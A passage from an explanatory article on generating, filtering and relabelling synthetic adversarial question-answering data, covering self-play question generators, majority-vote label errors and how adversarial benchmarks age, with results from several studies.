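4. If the two answers match, the program keeps the question. Otherwise it discards it.

The researchers ran this procedure on 8 million passages from Wikipedia. The filter kept 2.4 million questions from models trained on SQuAD2, a version of SQuAD that adds unanswerable questions, and 3.2 million from models trained on NaturalQuestions. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, 39% of the 46 questions that passed the filter were correct, compared with 16% of the 44 that failed.

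If these rates hold for the whole collection, the filter raised the share of correct questions from about a quarter to 39%, but it was unreliable on individual questions. Most of the questions it kept were still wrong. Because it rejected 60% to 70% of all questions, it also discarded, by the same rates, between 38% and 49% of the correct ones.

Even so, the filtered data was useful. BERT scored 82.8 F1 on SQuAD2 when it trained on 3 million synthetic examples before the human ones, up from 81.9 with the human data alone. Models that trained first on filtered questions also did better than models that trained first on unfiltered ones. All of them then trained on human data, which probably corrected some of what they had learned from wrong labels.

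Later pipelines use different models to check the synthetic questions. *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data* (2020) uses BERT to pick answers, GPT-2 to write questions and another BERT model to check them. *Improved Synthetic Training for Reading Comprehension* (2020) recommends checking with a different model from the one being trained, preferably a stronger one. *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023) has GPT-4 answer its own questions a second time, and predicts that this will improve precision but somewhat lower recall.

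A stronger checker keeps more of the hard questions, but any checker discards the questions it cannot answer itself. This matters little if the aim is a large supply of ordinary questions, but it is a serious problem for adversarial data. The checker is often about as capable as the model being trained, so that model can probably already answer the questions that pass. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo and colleagues instead looked for generated questions that a model got wrong. They could do this because a person then corrected each question before it entered the dataset.

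### Scoring questions without answering them

*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* compares several filters on the same pool of roughly 567,000 questions. The researchers trained a RoBERTa model on what each filter kept and tested it on AdversarialQA. These are the F1 scores on the RoBERTa part, the hardest of the three:

| Method | What it does | F1 on the RoBERTa part |
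|---|---|---|
| No filter | Keeps everything | 32.8 |
| Generator confidence | Drops questions that BART considered improbable | 34.8 |
| Influence functions | Drops questions expected to increase error on validation data | 36.4 |
| Answer-candidate confidence | Drops questions about spans that the answer selector was unsure of | 36.5 |
| Agreement of six models | Keeps questions for which all six return the intended answer | 40.3 |
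| Self-training relabelling | Replaces the answer with one on which models agree | 44.6 |
| Relabelling and answer-candidate confidence | Combines the two | 45.9 |

Generator confidence is the probability BART assigned to a question when generating it. It measures how typical the wording is, and a typically worded question, such as "What is the first place mentioned?", can still be paired with the wrong answer.

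Answer-candidate confidence is an estimate by SAL, the answer selector, of how likely people are to ask about a span. SAL makes this estimate before the question is generated, so filtering on it can remove odd spans but can't detect a question that doesn't fit its answer.

Influence functions estimate what would happen to a model's error on a validation set if one more example entered the training data. Actually retraining the model once for each of 567,000 questions would be impossibly slow, so the method uses an approximation:

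$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\hat\theta)^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Here *z* is the synthetic example, θ̂ is the trained model's parameters, and *L* is the loss, which grows as the model's answers get worse. Each gradient ∇ gives the direction in which a loss rises fastest, and *H* describes how sharply the training loss curves around θ̂. If the two gradients point in roughly the same direction, a training step that reduces the loss on *z* also reduces it on the validation set, and the result is negative. If the result is positive, the filter drops the example.

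This method did no better than answer-candidate confidence, although in principle it is closer to the goal than either confidence score because it directly estimates an example's effect on performance. One likely reason is that the formula describes a tiny change to one trained model, but adding hundreds of thousands of questions is a large change.

### Agreement and relabelling

The other filtering methods use models to answer the questions. The researchers used six RoBERTa models trained with different random seeds. The strict version of this filter keeps a question only if all six models return the intended answer.

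RoBERTa's score rose by 7.5 points even though the filter removed more than half of the data, so cleaner labels helped more here than additional questions. But the filter probably removed many good questions too. In the manual check, even the worst versions of the generator produced valid questions 70% of the time, while all six models agreed with the intended answer on only 44% of the pool. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because people chose the answers in the manual check and SAL chose them in the pool.

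Relabelling tries to rescue some of these questions. If BART wrote a sound question for the wrong answer, a correct new answer makes it usable. The best version of the rule works like this:

- If at least five of the six models return the intended answer, keep the question as it is.
- Otherwise, if at least two models agree with each other, replace the intended answer with theirs.
- If no two models agree, discard the question.

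An invented passage reads, "The mill opened in 1821. Its owner, Ann Pike, sold it to her cousin Tom Reed in 1840, and a fire destroyed it two years later."

| Question | Intended answer | What the six models return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sold the mill? | Ann Pike | Ann Pike (five), Tom Reed (one) | Keep "Ann Pike" |
| Who owned the mill when it burned down? | Ann Pike | Tom Reed (four), Ann Pike (one), her cousin (one) | Relabel as "Tom Reed" |
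| What ended the mill's working life? | a fire | fire; a fire destroyed it; 1840; sold it; two years later; Tom Reed | Discard |

The strict filter would have discarded all three questions, including the first, which only one model got wrong. Relabelling keeps the first question and corrects the second. The third is a fair question with a correct answer, but the rule still discards it. Two of the models found the fire but chose spans with different boundaries, so an exact-match comparison counts them as disagreeing.

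The rule does not settle ties. If three models return "Tom Reed" and three return "Ann Pike", both answers have enough support. One reasonable choice is to keep the intended answer if it is among the tied ones and discard the question otherwise.

If relabelling uses the most common answer, the first part of the rule changes nothing, because an intended answer returned by five models is already the most common one. Apart from ties, the six models decide every label, regardless of the answer that BART received. This makes sense for a generator that often writes a question for the wrong answer, but it also means that the labels can only be as good as the six models.

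Adding the answer-candidate threshold to relabelling raised the score from 44.6 to 45.9. A threshold can only remove questions, so the improvement can't come from more data. The effects of corrected answers and more data are harder to separate when comparing relabelling with the strict filter, because relabelling both corrects answers and keeps far more questions.

### When the models agree on a wrong answer

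Agreement between models is good evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose that two models each answer a certain kind of question correctly with probability *p*, independently of each other, and that when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer with probability *s*. If they agree, the probability that they are right is

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + s(1-p)^2}$$

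| | Wrong answers rarely match (*s* = 0.1) | Wrong answers usually match (*s* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Easier questions (*p* = 0.6) | 96% | 74% |
| Harder questions (*p* = 0.3) | 65% | 19% |

In this illustrative example, relabelling is most dangerous on hard questions that lead models to the same mistake, where most of the agreed answers would be wrong. The actual rule is more lenient than this two-model case, because six models form 15 pairs and agreement within any one pair triggers a new label.

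The six models are likely to make many of the same mistakes because they have the same design. In "Beat the AI", copies of RoBERTa retrained with new seeds still missed most of the questions that the original had answered incorrectly.

To answer the earlier question about which musician was in the film *Stormy Monday*, a reader has to know who Sting is. If five models returned the first actor in the cast list, the rule would replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The question would still look adversarial, but training on it would reinforce the shortcut it was meant to discourage.

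Relabelling still helped overall. It gained 4.3 points over the strict filter on the RoBERTa part, where people wrote the answers, and a model that had mainly learned the ensemble's mistakes shouldn't have improved that much there. Either most of the new labels were right or the wrong ones did little damage, but we can't tell which from the score. The model could also have got worse on particular kinds of question despite the net gain.

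How much the pipeline relies on human work also depends on the six models' training data. If they were trained on AdversarialQA, every relabelled answer draws on human-written adversarial questions, as the generator does. Using models trained only on SQuAD would remove this input from relabelling, but would probably make the answers much less accurate, because those models get most hard questions wrong.

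### Labels from current models

Developers now often use the same idea with a single language model. The model answers a question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and the most common answer becomes the label. This is called a majority vote, although the winning answer may have less than half of the votes. Because all the answers come from one model, any systematic mistake is likely to appear in several of them.

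In *Tempo-Zero*, Zhu, Zou and colleagues (2026) describe a model that gave eight answers to a question about a video of a shell game. Only two were correct, and a wrong answer won the vote and became the label. The researchers warn that training on such labels can reinforce mistakes that a model's answers share.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of majority answers that are wrong rises sharply as questions get harder. It also describes how training can reinforce these errors. If the model is rewarded for matching a popular wrong answer, it gives that answer more often, which makes the next vote even more one-sided.

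*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a related decline in a model that trains on its own answers to larger problems in each round. When the model found the longest run in a sequence directly, the accuracy of its labels fell from 87.1% to 54.9% over the rounds. When it solved smaller pieces and combined the results, accuracy fell only from 94.5% to 89.5%, and a filter kept it above 96%. On addition, the accuracy of the combined labels fell from 38.0% to 3.2% without the filter, because carrying digits between the pieces caused errors. With the filter, it stayed above 96%. A good filter can greatly improve label accuracy, but these tasks have small parts that a program can define exactly, and questions about a passage rarely do.

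Wrong labels do not always ruin training. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) studies reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for answers that match the label. Across five models, majority-vote labels and correct labels gave training directions that agreed as closely as those from two separate batches of correct labels. This happened because the mistakes pushed the model in unrelated directions on different questions and mostly cancelled out. Randomly changing up to 30% of the correct labels preserved the direction, but changing the same share according to a common rule destroyed it. Models trained with correct labels still performed better in the end.

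For question answering, this suggests that the pattern of the mistakes matters more than their number. Mistakes may do more damage when all six models choose the sentence with the most matching words than when each model misreads a different name in a different passage. The shared mistakes follow a rule that adversarial questions are often written to exploit. The experiment used rewards, whereas RoBERTa was trained directly on answers, so the 30% figure may not carry over.

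Two further results suggest that strict filtering can do more harm than good. *MILES* (2026) uses majority votes to train a component that selects stored instructions for a language model. Majority answers with strong agreement were more accurate than majority answers overall. But removing the strong-agreement answers that were wrong left accuracy on a mathematics competition about the same. Removing the memory built from those wrong answers lowered accuracy slightly, probably because less material remained.

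*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trains a model to judge answers to questions about images. The researchers built pairs of better and worse answers in two ways, by majority vote and by comparison with the known correct answer. The majority-vote pairs gave results 8.6% and 9.5% better on two tests. Part of the advantage came from having more pairs, but some remained when the numbers were equal. In one example, the judge preferred an answer for its style and missed its transcription error. A correct final answer can therefore come with poor reasoning, and a roundtrip filter likewise cannot detect when a model finds the right span through a shortcut.

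Researchers can also use a model to check whether a question is sound before training on it. These models tend to make mistakes on the hardest questions. For example, Peng and colleagues found that their checker rejected solvable problems that were too difficult for it.

The cleanest labels come from verifiers that compute the answer or check a proof. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), a model writes simpler versions of mathematical problems it hasn't solved, and the Lean compiler checks each attempted solution, so the labels don't depend on agreement between attempts. Zhu and colleagues also replaced the vote, using programs that render a video and record every event in it, so the correct answer is known before the model sees the question. They also discard questions whose answers don't hold for the frames the model receives. Neither method works for an arbitrary Wikipedia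 passage, because no program can compute who "the artist who represented the Art Deco style" is without reading the text.

People therefore still need to check at least a sample. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 practitioners who build generative AI systems, and found that most validation consists of "spot-checking" or "eyeballing". Such checks are often too small to measure label accuracy well. With 46 questions, as in Alberti and colleagues' hand check, an observed rate of 39% is compatible with a true rate from about 25% to 53%. About 400 randomly drawn questions would narrow the margin to 5 points either way. A developer who relabels half a million questions could check that many, and would learn most by sampling separately from the questions whose answers the models had changed.

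## Generators that adapt to the model being trained

Newer systems give the generator feedback on whether its questions are hard, which the BART generator lacked. The generator proposes a question, the model being trained (the solver) answers it several times, and the generator receives a reward based on those answers. Training then updates both, and the cycle repeats. Researchers call this self-play because the generator and the solver usually start as copies of one language model.

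The steps match those of dynamic adversarial data collection:

| Step | People writing against a model | A generator writing against a solver |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | A person reads a passage and writes a question and its answer | A language model writes a question, with or without a document |
| Answering | The model answers once | The solver answers eight or ten times, with some randomness |
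| Feedback | The writer sees whether the model failed, and may earn a bonus if it did | The generator earns most if about half of the answers match the reference |
| Checking | Other people answer or label the question | A majority vote, a document or a program supplies the reference answer |
| Selecting | The project keeps the failures, or every attempt | Some systems keep only questions of medium difficulty |
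| Retraining | The model trains on the new questions, and the writers look for new weaknesses | The solver and the generator both train |

The biggest difference between generators and human question writers is the feedback they get. Usually nobody checks whether a generator's questions are fair, so its reward is higher for questions that the solver sometimes gets right.

### Rewarding questions at the edge of the solver's ability

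The way the solver learns is another reason for this. Each of its answers scores 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. Training makes answers that scored above the average for that question more likely, and answers that scored below it less likely. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the solver learns nothing from the question. The scores vary most when half the answers are right.

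Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use a reward that falls in a straight line on either side of one half:

$$r = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

Here *p* is the share of answers that match the reference. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, use a bell-shaped reward based on the variance of the scores, which is *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at one half:

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(p(1-p) - 0.25)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

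For a solver that answers eight times, the two formulas give:

| Answers that match the reference | R-Zero's formula | SPICE's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 4 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0.04 |

A question with eight matches is too easy to teach the solver anything. If a question has no matches, it may be too hard for the solver or it may be flawed. Without human validators to tell hard questions from flawed ones, giving both a low reward is the cautious choice.

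R-Zero is not given the correct answers. It treats the solver's most common answer as correct, so *p* measures agreement, not accuracy. Suppose all eight answers to a question are wrong. If four are the same and the other four all differ, *p* is one half, the generator gets the full reward, and the shared wrong answer becomes the training label. If all eight are the same, *p* is 1 and the generator gets no reward.

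Human attackers hope to find questions that a model gets wrong in the same way every time. R-Zero's reward counts such questions as too easy. SPICE would mark the answers wrong against an independent reference answer, but would still give the questions almost no reward. Both loops therefore concentrate on skills that the solver has partly learned, and probably do less about its consistent mistakes.

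Rewarding the generator for the model's failures may not solve this. Liu and colleagues tried four rewards in their own system, and a reward equal to one minus the success rate did worst, averaging 40.7 across their benchmarks. R-Zero's reward averaged 43.6 and the variance reward 44.9. The gap between the last two is small, but the results suggest that rewarding failures, which works for people with validators, can fail for a generator without them.

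### Writing from nothing or from documents

R-Zero's generator gets no passages and no example questions, only an instruction to write a new and difficult competition problem in mathematics. One round works like this:

1. The generator trains for five steps against a frozen solver. It loses reward for questions that share much of their wording with others in the same batch.
2. The generator writes 8,000 questions.
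3. The solver answers each question ten times. The program keeps the question if between three and seven answers match the most common one.
4. The solver trains for 15 steps on the questions that remain.

This loop draws only on what the original model already contained. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that such loops tend to recycle concepts the solver already knows, and that adding documents is a common remedy.

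SPICE draws on 20,000 documents. The generator reads one and writes a question together with an answer taken from it. The solver sees only the question. One document gives the diameters of the Sun and the Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun, 149,600,000 km. Early in training, the generator asked for the diameter of the Moon. Later, it described a moon of the same diameter that orbits at 374,000 km and exactly covers a star the size of the Sun, and asked how far away the star is. To answer, the solver has to realise that the ratio of diameter to distance must be the same for both:

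$$\frac{3{,}475}{374{,}000} = \frac{1{,}391{,}000}{d}, \qquad d \approx 149{,}700{,}000 \text{ km}$$

The nearest of the four options is the figure from the document.

Liu and colleagues argue that documents keep the answers accurate. Documents do help, but an answer copied from one can still be the answer to a different question, which was BART's usual mistake. Unlike a model doing extractive question answering, the solver in SPICE can't read the passage, so a question may be hard only because the solver never learned a fact.

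SPICE uses a single model to write and answer questions, which may work because the solver cannot see the document. When Huang and colleagues used a single model for both roles in R-Zero, its scores peaked after one round, and 63.4% of its first-round labels were correct, compared with 71.0% for two separate models. They attribute this to the model becoming overconfident when it answers its own questions.

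Other systems apply the loop to question answering with a search engine. *Dr. Zero* (2026) generates questions that require linking varying numbers of facts, and it uses no human-written training questions. In *π-Play* (2026), the questions became harder during training. A fixed solver scored 57.1 on questions from the 50th training step and 45.1 on those from the 150th.

A knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between entities, gives more control over the reference answer. The generator in *SPARK* (2026) turns a path through a graph of scientific documents into a question, which the solver must answer without access to the graph. *Evolve on Graph* (2026) also checks that each question is valid and scores the solver by F1 because a question may have several correct answers. These methods can verify the chain of facts behind a question only if the graph contains those facts.

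### Gains on fixed benchmarks

R-Zero improved every model that Huang and colleagues trained, but the improvement did not last. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models. B stands for billions of parameters.

| Model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
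| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and some of it didn't depend on adaptation. The *R-Zero* project page reports that an 8B model's score rose from 49.2 to 54.7 over three rounds. Questions from an untrained generator alone raised it to 51.9, about half of that gain.

Self-play also made human data more useful. Huang and colleagues trained models on human-labelled, non-adversarial mathematics problems, and the best scores were 2.35 points higher for the 4B model and 3.69 points higher for the 8B model when the models had first been trained with R-Zero.

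Liu and colleagues compared SPICE with R-Zero and with a much larger generator, Qwen3-32B, that did not adapt. These are averages over 11 benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning:

| Model | Before | R-Zero | Larger fixed generator | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
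| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

An adaptive generator did not always work better than a stronger fixed one. The fixed generator beat R-Zero on both of the smaller models, but SPICE beat the fixed generator on all four models. In a separate test on the 4B model, SPICE scored 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them. Using only mathematical documents gave the best mathematics scores and the worst general ones, and using only general documents did the reverse.

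All of these scores come from fixed benchmarks. The researchers also tested solvers on questions from earlier or later generators, and SPICE's solver improved from 55% to 85% on questions from a fixed generator. This shows that the solver got better at answering questions from a generator used in its own training. Neither this result nor higher benchmark accuracy shows that the solver is harder for new human attackers to fool. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* tested finished models against people, but its generator, BART, did not adapt to the model being trained.

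### Old questions in new words

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, ran R-Zero for five rounds, and the 4B model's score fell from 49.1 to 42.9, almost back to where it started. The questions had become repetitive, but R-Zero's penalty missed this because it only compares wording within a batch. A generator can return to an old question in a later round, or keep a calculation and change the story around it. For example, a problem about chickens and rabbits can need the same steps as one about cars and wheels. GPT-4o judged 71% of the new questions equivalent to earlier ones at first, and 84% by the end.

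Their system has another model translate each question into a short program with generic variable names. It then penalises the generator if the program resembles those from earlier questions. The solver also practises on some old questions so that it doesn't forget them. With these changes, the 4B model was still improving in the fifth round, when it reached 52.6, but the share of repeated questions fell only from 59% to 53%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not suit subjects that are hard to express as code, which would include most questions about a passage.

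Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) found in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* that most of the loss of variety happened between the first and second rounds. As a cruder remedy, they blocked a random 15% or 25% of the generator's words and word pieces in each batch so that it could not converge on a fixed template. After five rounds, an 8B solver averaged 43.8 with a quarter of the vocabulary blocked, compared with 39.4 without blocking and 38.9 before any training. Blocking a quarter was too much for the 4B model and lowered its average from 38.3 to 36.5.

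Drawing questions from documents doesn't guarantee variety either. *CasePlay* (2026) applied SPICE to medical texts and found limited gains. It reports that the generator concentrated on particular points of knowledge, and that there was a mismatch between the difficulty and quality of questions.

### More wrong answers in each round

Huang and colleagues treated GPT-4o's answers as correct and found that the accuracy of R-Zero's majority-vote labels fell from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third. A separate check with Gemini gave lower accuracies, falling from 71.0% in the first round to 42.2% in the fourth.

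Wrong labels alone can't explain the later decline in scores, because the 0.6B model peaked when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model kept improving until only 48.8% were. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model only on its own output also narrows what it does.

Dineen and colleagues used the generator's stated answer as the label instead of a vote, and these labels also became less accurate. The share of stated answers that were correct fell from between 56% and 81% in the first round, depending on the set-up, to about 32% to 39% in the last. In the final round of the ordinary 8B run, GPT-4.1-mini judged 465 of the 510 medium-difficulty questions to be properly posed, but agreed with the stated answer to only 163. If its judgements are roughly right, most of the faulty examples were sound questions with wrong answers, as with BART.

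To test whether variety matters when the answers are right, the researchers kept only questions whose answers GPT-5-mini had reached independently, and trained a new 4B model on them. The model averaged 38.2 with questions from the ordinary generator and 41.3 with those from the generator that had part of its vocabulary blocked. Variety would therefore still matter even with better answer checking.

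### Plateaus

*Learning What to Practice* (2026) works more like a human attacker, recording the causes of the solver's errors and generating questions aimed at them, alongside freely chosen ones. The solver's average mathematics score rose for five rounds to 72.3%, then slipped to 71.4% by the seventh. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* finds the same rise and fall in many methods that derive rewards from the model's own outputs. Such rewards reinforce the answers the model already tends to give, which helps only while its confidence is a good guide to correctness.

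Reliable answer checks don't prevent a plateau by themselves. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, the Lean compiler checks every proof, so a single success in eight attempts shows that a problem is solvable. The reward can then favour the hardest solvable problems. The generator's reward is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of successful attempts, so one success in eight gives 0.875 and four give 0.5. The reward is zero if every attempt fails or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in its batch.

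With this reward alone, the generator learned to write needlessly complicated problems. Over 80% eventually had conclusions that joined alternatives with "or", which were hard to prove but didn't help the solver with the problems it was meant to solve. Freezing the generator didn't work either, because the solver soon learned all it could from the generator's problems.

The researchers added a third copy of the model, the Guide, which scores each generated problem for clarity and for relevance to an unsolved one. The program multiplies this score by the difficulty reward. After 200 rounds, the 7B solver had solved more of the target problems than a 671B model did with four attempts at each. The system's eventual solve rate, estimated from fitted curves, is 7% higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning. People set the Guide's standards, though. The researchers read the problems from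 a long trial and revised the Guide's instructions to penalize the flaws they found.

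## What fixed test sets show about synthetic data

Every model answers the same questions on a fixed test set, so researchers can easily compare kinds of training data and repeat the comparison later. The self-play studies and most of the experiments in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* relied on fixed tests. However, a score on an adversarial test depends partly on which model the question writers were trying to fool and how much models have improved since.

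### Questions that only one copy gets wrong

Bartolo and colleagues retrained BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa with new random seeds, and the new copies of each model could answer some of the AdversarialQA questions that the original had answered incorrectly. On the validation questions, retraining raised BERT's exact match (EM) score from 0 to 19.7 and BiDAF's from 0 to 10.7, although none of the new copies was a better model than the original.

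An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose people write 100 questions. Every copy of BERT misses 29 of them, every copy gets 35 right, and each copy has a 50% chance of answering each of the other 36 correctly. The original copy misses 29 + 18 = 47 questions, and these become the test. A second copy gets about 9 of the 47 right, so it scores 19% on the test while the original scores 0%, even though the two are equally good and each answers 53 of the full 100 correctly. The example roughly matches the real data, in which writers fooled BERT 47.1% of the time.

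A retrained copy is therefore the right baseline for judging an improvement, rather than the copy the writers faced. Bartolo and colleagues also suggest using several models as the adversary, so the test depends less on any one model.

Most of the difficulty of adversarial questions carries over to other models. In the randomised study by Kaushik and colleagues, a RoBERTa model trained on the same data as the BERT model that question writers tried to fool scored 32.7 exact match (EM) on questions written without a model and 7.3 on questions that had fooled BERT.

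### A disadvantage for the model in the loop

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied whether an adversarial test is fair to the model used to build it. Most of their experiments used an automatic filter called AFLite instead of human writers, which let them try 18 models as the adversary. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representations of the examples, then removes the examples that the classifiers usually get right, leaving those that are hard for that adversary.

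On MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The ranking of the models also changed with the adversary. When the adversary and the tested model came from the same pre-trained model, almost every model fell several places, and none rose. The filter also tended to keep examples on which human labellers had disagreed, so the rankings depended heavily on disputed labels.

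Phang and colleagues had less evidence on tests written by people. They trained models on standard inference data and tested them on Adversarial NLI. In the second and third rounds, most models did about as well as random guessing, but RoBERTa-large scored markedly lower. A model that can't solve a problem should still match random guessing. RoBERTa-large did worse because the writers had looked for examples that other copies of it got wrong. Only two of the 18 models had served as adversaries for human writers, so Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about how large this effect usually is.

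The same pattern appears on AdversarialQA, even after the models are trained on all of its parts. On the RoBERTa part, BERT scored 54.2 F1 and RoBERTa 52.7. On the BERT part, RoBERTa scored 65.1 and BERT 62.2. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that each type of model may have its own weaknesses.

This matters for synthetic data because most of the experiments trained RoBERTa. The RoBERTa part of the test set exaggerates that model's improvement over SQuAD-only training. The BERT part and comparisons between two RoBERTa models both trained on AdversarialQA are fairer tests.

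### How adversarial tests age

An adversarial test can become outdated quickly. BiDAF scored 5.5 F1 on the test questions written against it, but by the time Bartolo and colleagues published the dataset, the best RoBERTa model was within 5 points of a non-expert on the same questions. That left little room to measure further progress on the BiDAF part of the dataset.

Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose a way to measure this ageing. They collect answers from people and models, and use them to estimate each one's skill and each question's difficulty. A question's score is then

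$$\text{AdvScore} = \frac{\mu}{1+\delta}\,(1+\kappa)$$

Here *μ* is the chance that a skilled person answers correctly minus the chance that a skilled model does. *δ* is the disagreement among human experts, which lowers the score of ambiguous questions. *κ* raises the score of questions that separate strong answerers from weak ones. A dataset's score is the average score of its questions, and a negative score means the models do better than the people.

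They applied AdvScore to four datasets, using ten models released between 2020 and 2024. TrickMe, which people wrote to fool a question-answering model, had the highest score in 2020, but its score fell sharply, to 0.13. FM2, a set of fact-checking statements, and Bamboogle, a set of two-step general-knowledge questions, have had negative scores since 2022. AdvQA, their own new dataset, had the best score, 0.31, but this is less impressive than it looks because they had used AdvScore to reward its writers.

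Adversarial NLI has also become easier for language models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, report these average accuracies over its three rounds:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, trained on Adversarial NLI (2020) | 56.1% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 61.6% |
| GPT-4o | 71.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2% |
| Grok 4.7, on the first 400 items of each task | 77.9% |

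Only the RoBERTa model had been fine-tuned for the task. The best achievable score is probably higher, because only Grok 4.7 reasoned before answering and the comparison did not include the strongest current models.

Adversarial NLI is still hard for smaller, narrower models. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) describes a 0.8-billion-parameter model that reads a graph of simple statements instead of the text. After training on SNLI alone, it scored 28.5%, 33.0% and 32.8% on the three rounds, no better than guessing. Training on Adversarial NLI raised these scores to 57.6%, 48.0% and 44.9%. The last two are close to RoBERTa-large's scores from 2020.

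Higher scores on Adversarial NLI don't mean that models have learned to exploit shortcuts in the test. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed every noun from the examples and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained. Models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of it on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on Adversarial NLI. Memorisation also seems unlikely to explain the scores. For about 70% of the examples in the first two rounds, the passage appeared in a public collection of training text for the OLMo models, but the statements people wrote about the passages rarely did. An old adversarial test can therefore still require more reading than a standard one, even if good models now do well on it.

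For RoBERTa, the harder parts of AdversarialQA still left enough room in 2021 to compare different kinds of training data.

### Training on synthetic questions alone

These are RoBERTa's F1 scores after training on either human or synthetic questions, from *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*:

| Training data | Number of questions | SQuAD | BiDAF part | BERT part | RoBERTa part |
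|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, SQuAD only | 87,599 | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| Synthetic, unfiltered | 87,598 | 84.7 | 58.8 | 44.1 | 28.8 |
| Synthetic, filtered and relabelled | 380,785 | 87.0 | 70.0 | 58.7 | 45.9 |
| Human, SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 117,599 | 86.9 | 72.2 | 65.3 | 54.2 |

Unfiltered synthetic questions were a poor substitute for human adversarial ones in training. On the BERT part, the model trained with synthetic questions scored 44.1 F1, barely better than with SQuAD alone, compared with 65.3 for the human data. On the BiDAF part, it scored lower than with SQuAD alone.

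The larger, cleaned dataset did much better. It matched the human data on SQuAD and scored 2.2, 6.6 and 8.3 points lower on the three adversarial parts. Adding AdversarialQA to SQuAD had raised RoBERTa's scores on those parts by 7.9, 21.8 and 27.5 points. The cleaned synthetic data achieved 70% to 72% of that improvement on each part, with no human questions in the training set.

The dataset was both larger and cleaner, and the researchers also varied its size to see what each change contributed:

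| Synthetic data | Number of questions | BiDAF part | BERT part | RoBERTa part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 87,000 | 55.2 | 45.6 | 33.5 |
| Unfiltered | 566,730 | 59.3 | 45.4 | 32.8 |
| Filtered and relabelled | 15,000 | 60.6 | 43.4 | 34.9 |
| Filtered and relabelled | 380,785 | 70.0 | 58.7 | 45.9 |

More unfiltered questions raised scores on the BiDAF part but made no difference on the two harder parts. More cleaned questions raised scores on all three parts, including by 11 points on the RoBERTa part and 15 on the BERT part. The comparison isn't exact, because the cleaned data grew about 25-fold and the unfiltered data only about sevenfold. Still, it suggests that generating more questions helps mainly when their answers are reliable.

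Much of relabelling's advantage over strict filtering probably came from keeping twice as many questions. In the same experiments, with 15,000 questions each, relabelling's lead on the RoBERTa part shrank from 4.3 points to 2.0, and it was 1.2 points behind on the BiDAF part.

Even "synthetic only" training depended on human adversarial questions, because the generator and the answer selector were both trained on AdversarialQA. When BART was trained on SQuAD questions alone, RoBERTa trained on its output scored 32.3 F1 on the BERT part instead of 44.1. The cleaned synthetic data therefore saved no human work in this experiment. The experiment did show that a model can get most of the benefit of human adversarial questions from the output of a generator trained on them, but this would save work only if developers could reuse the generator for new passages or new models.

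### Synthetic data first, human data second

A developer who already has human adversarial questions has no reason to leave them out. The researchers combined the two kinds of data by two-stage fine-tuning:

1. RoBERTa trains on the synthetic questions.
2. The same model then trains on SQuAD and AdversarialQA.

The researchers found two-stage training only marginally better than mixing all the questions and training once. A plausible explanation for the difference is that synthetic questions heavily outnumber human ones in the mix, and wrong synthetic labels keep influencing the model until the end of training. With two stages, the human questions come last and can correct some of what the model learned from bad labels.

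They trained two models in this way. SynQA started with 314,811 synthetic questions on SQuAD's passages. SynQA-Ext started with the same questions and 1.5 million more on other Wikipedia passages. These are average F1 scores over six random seeds:

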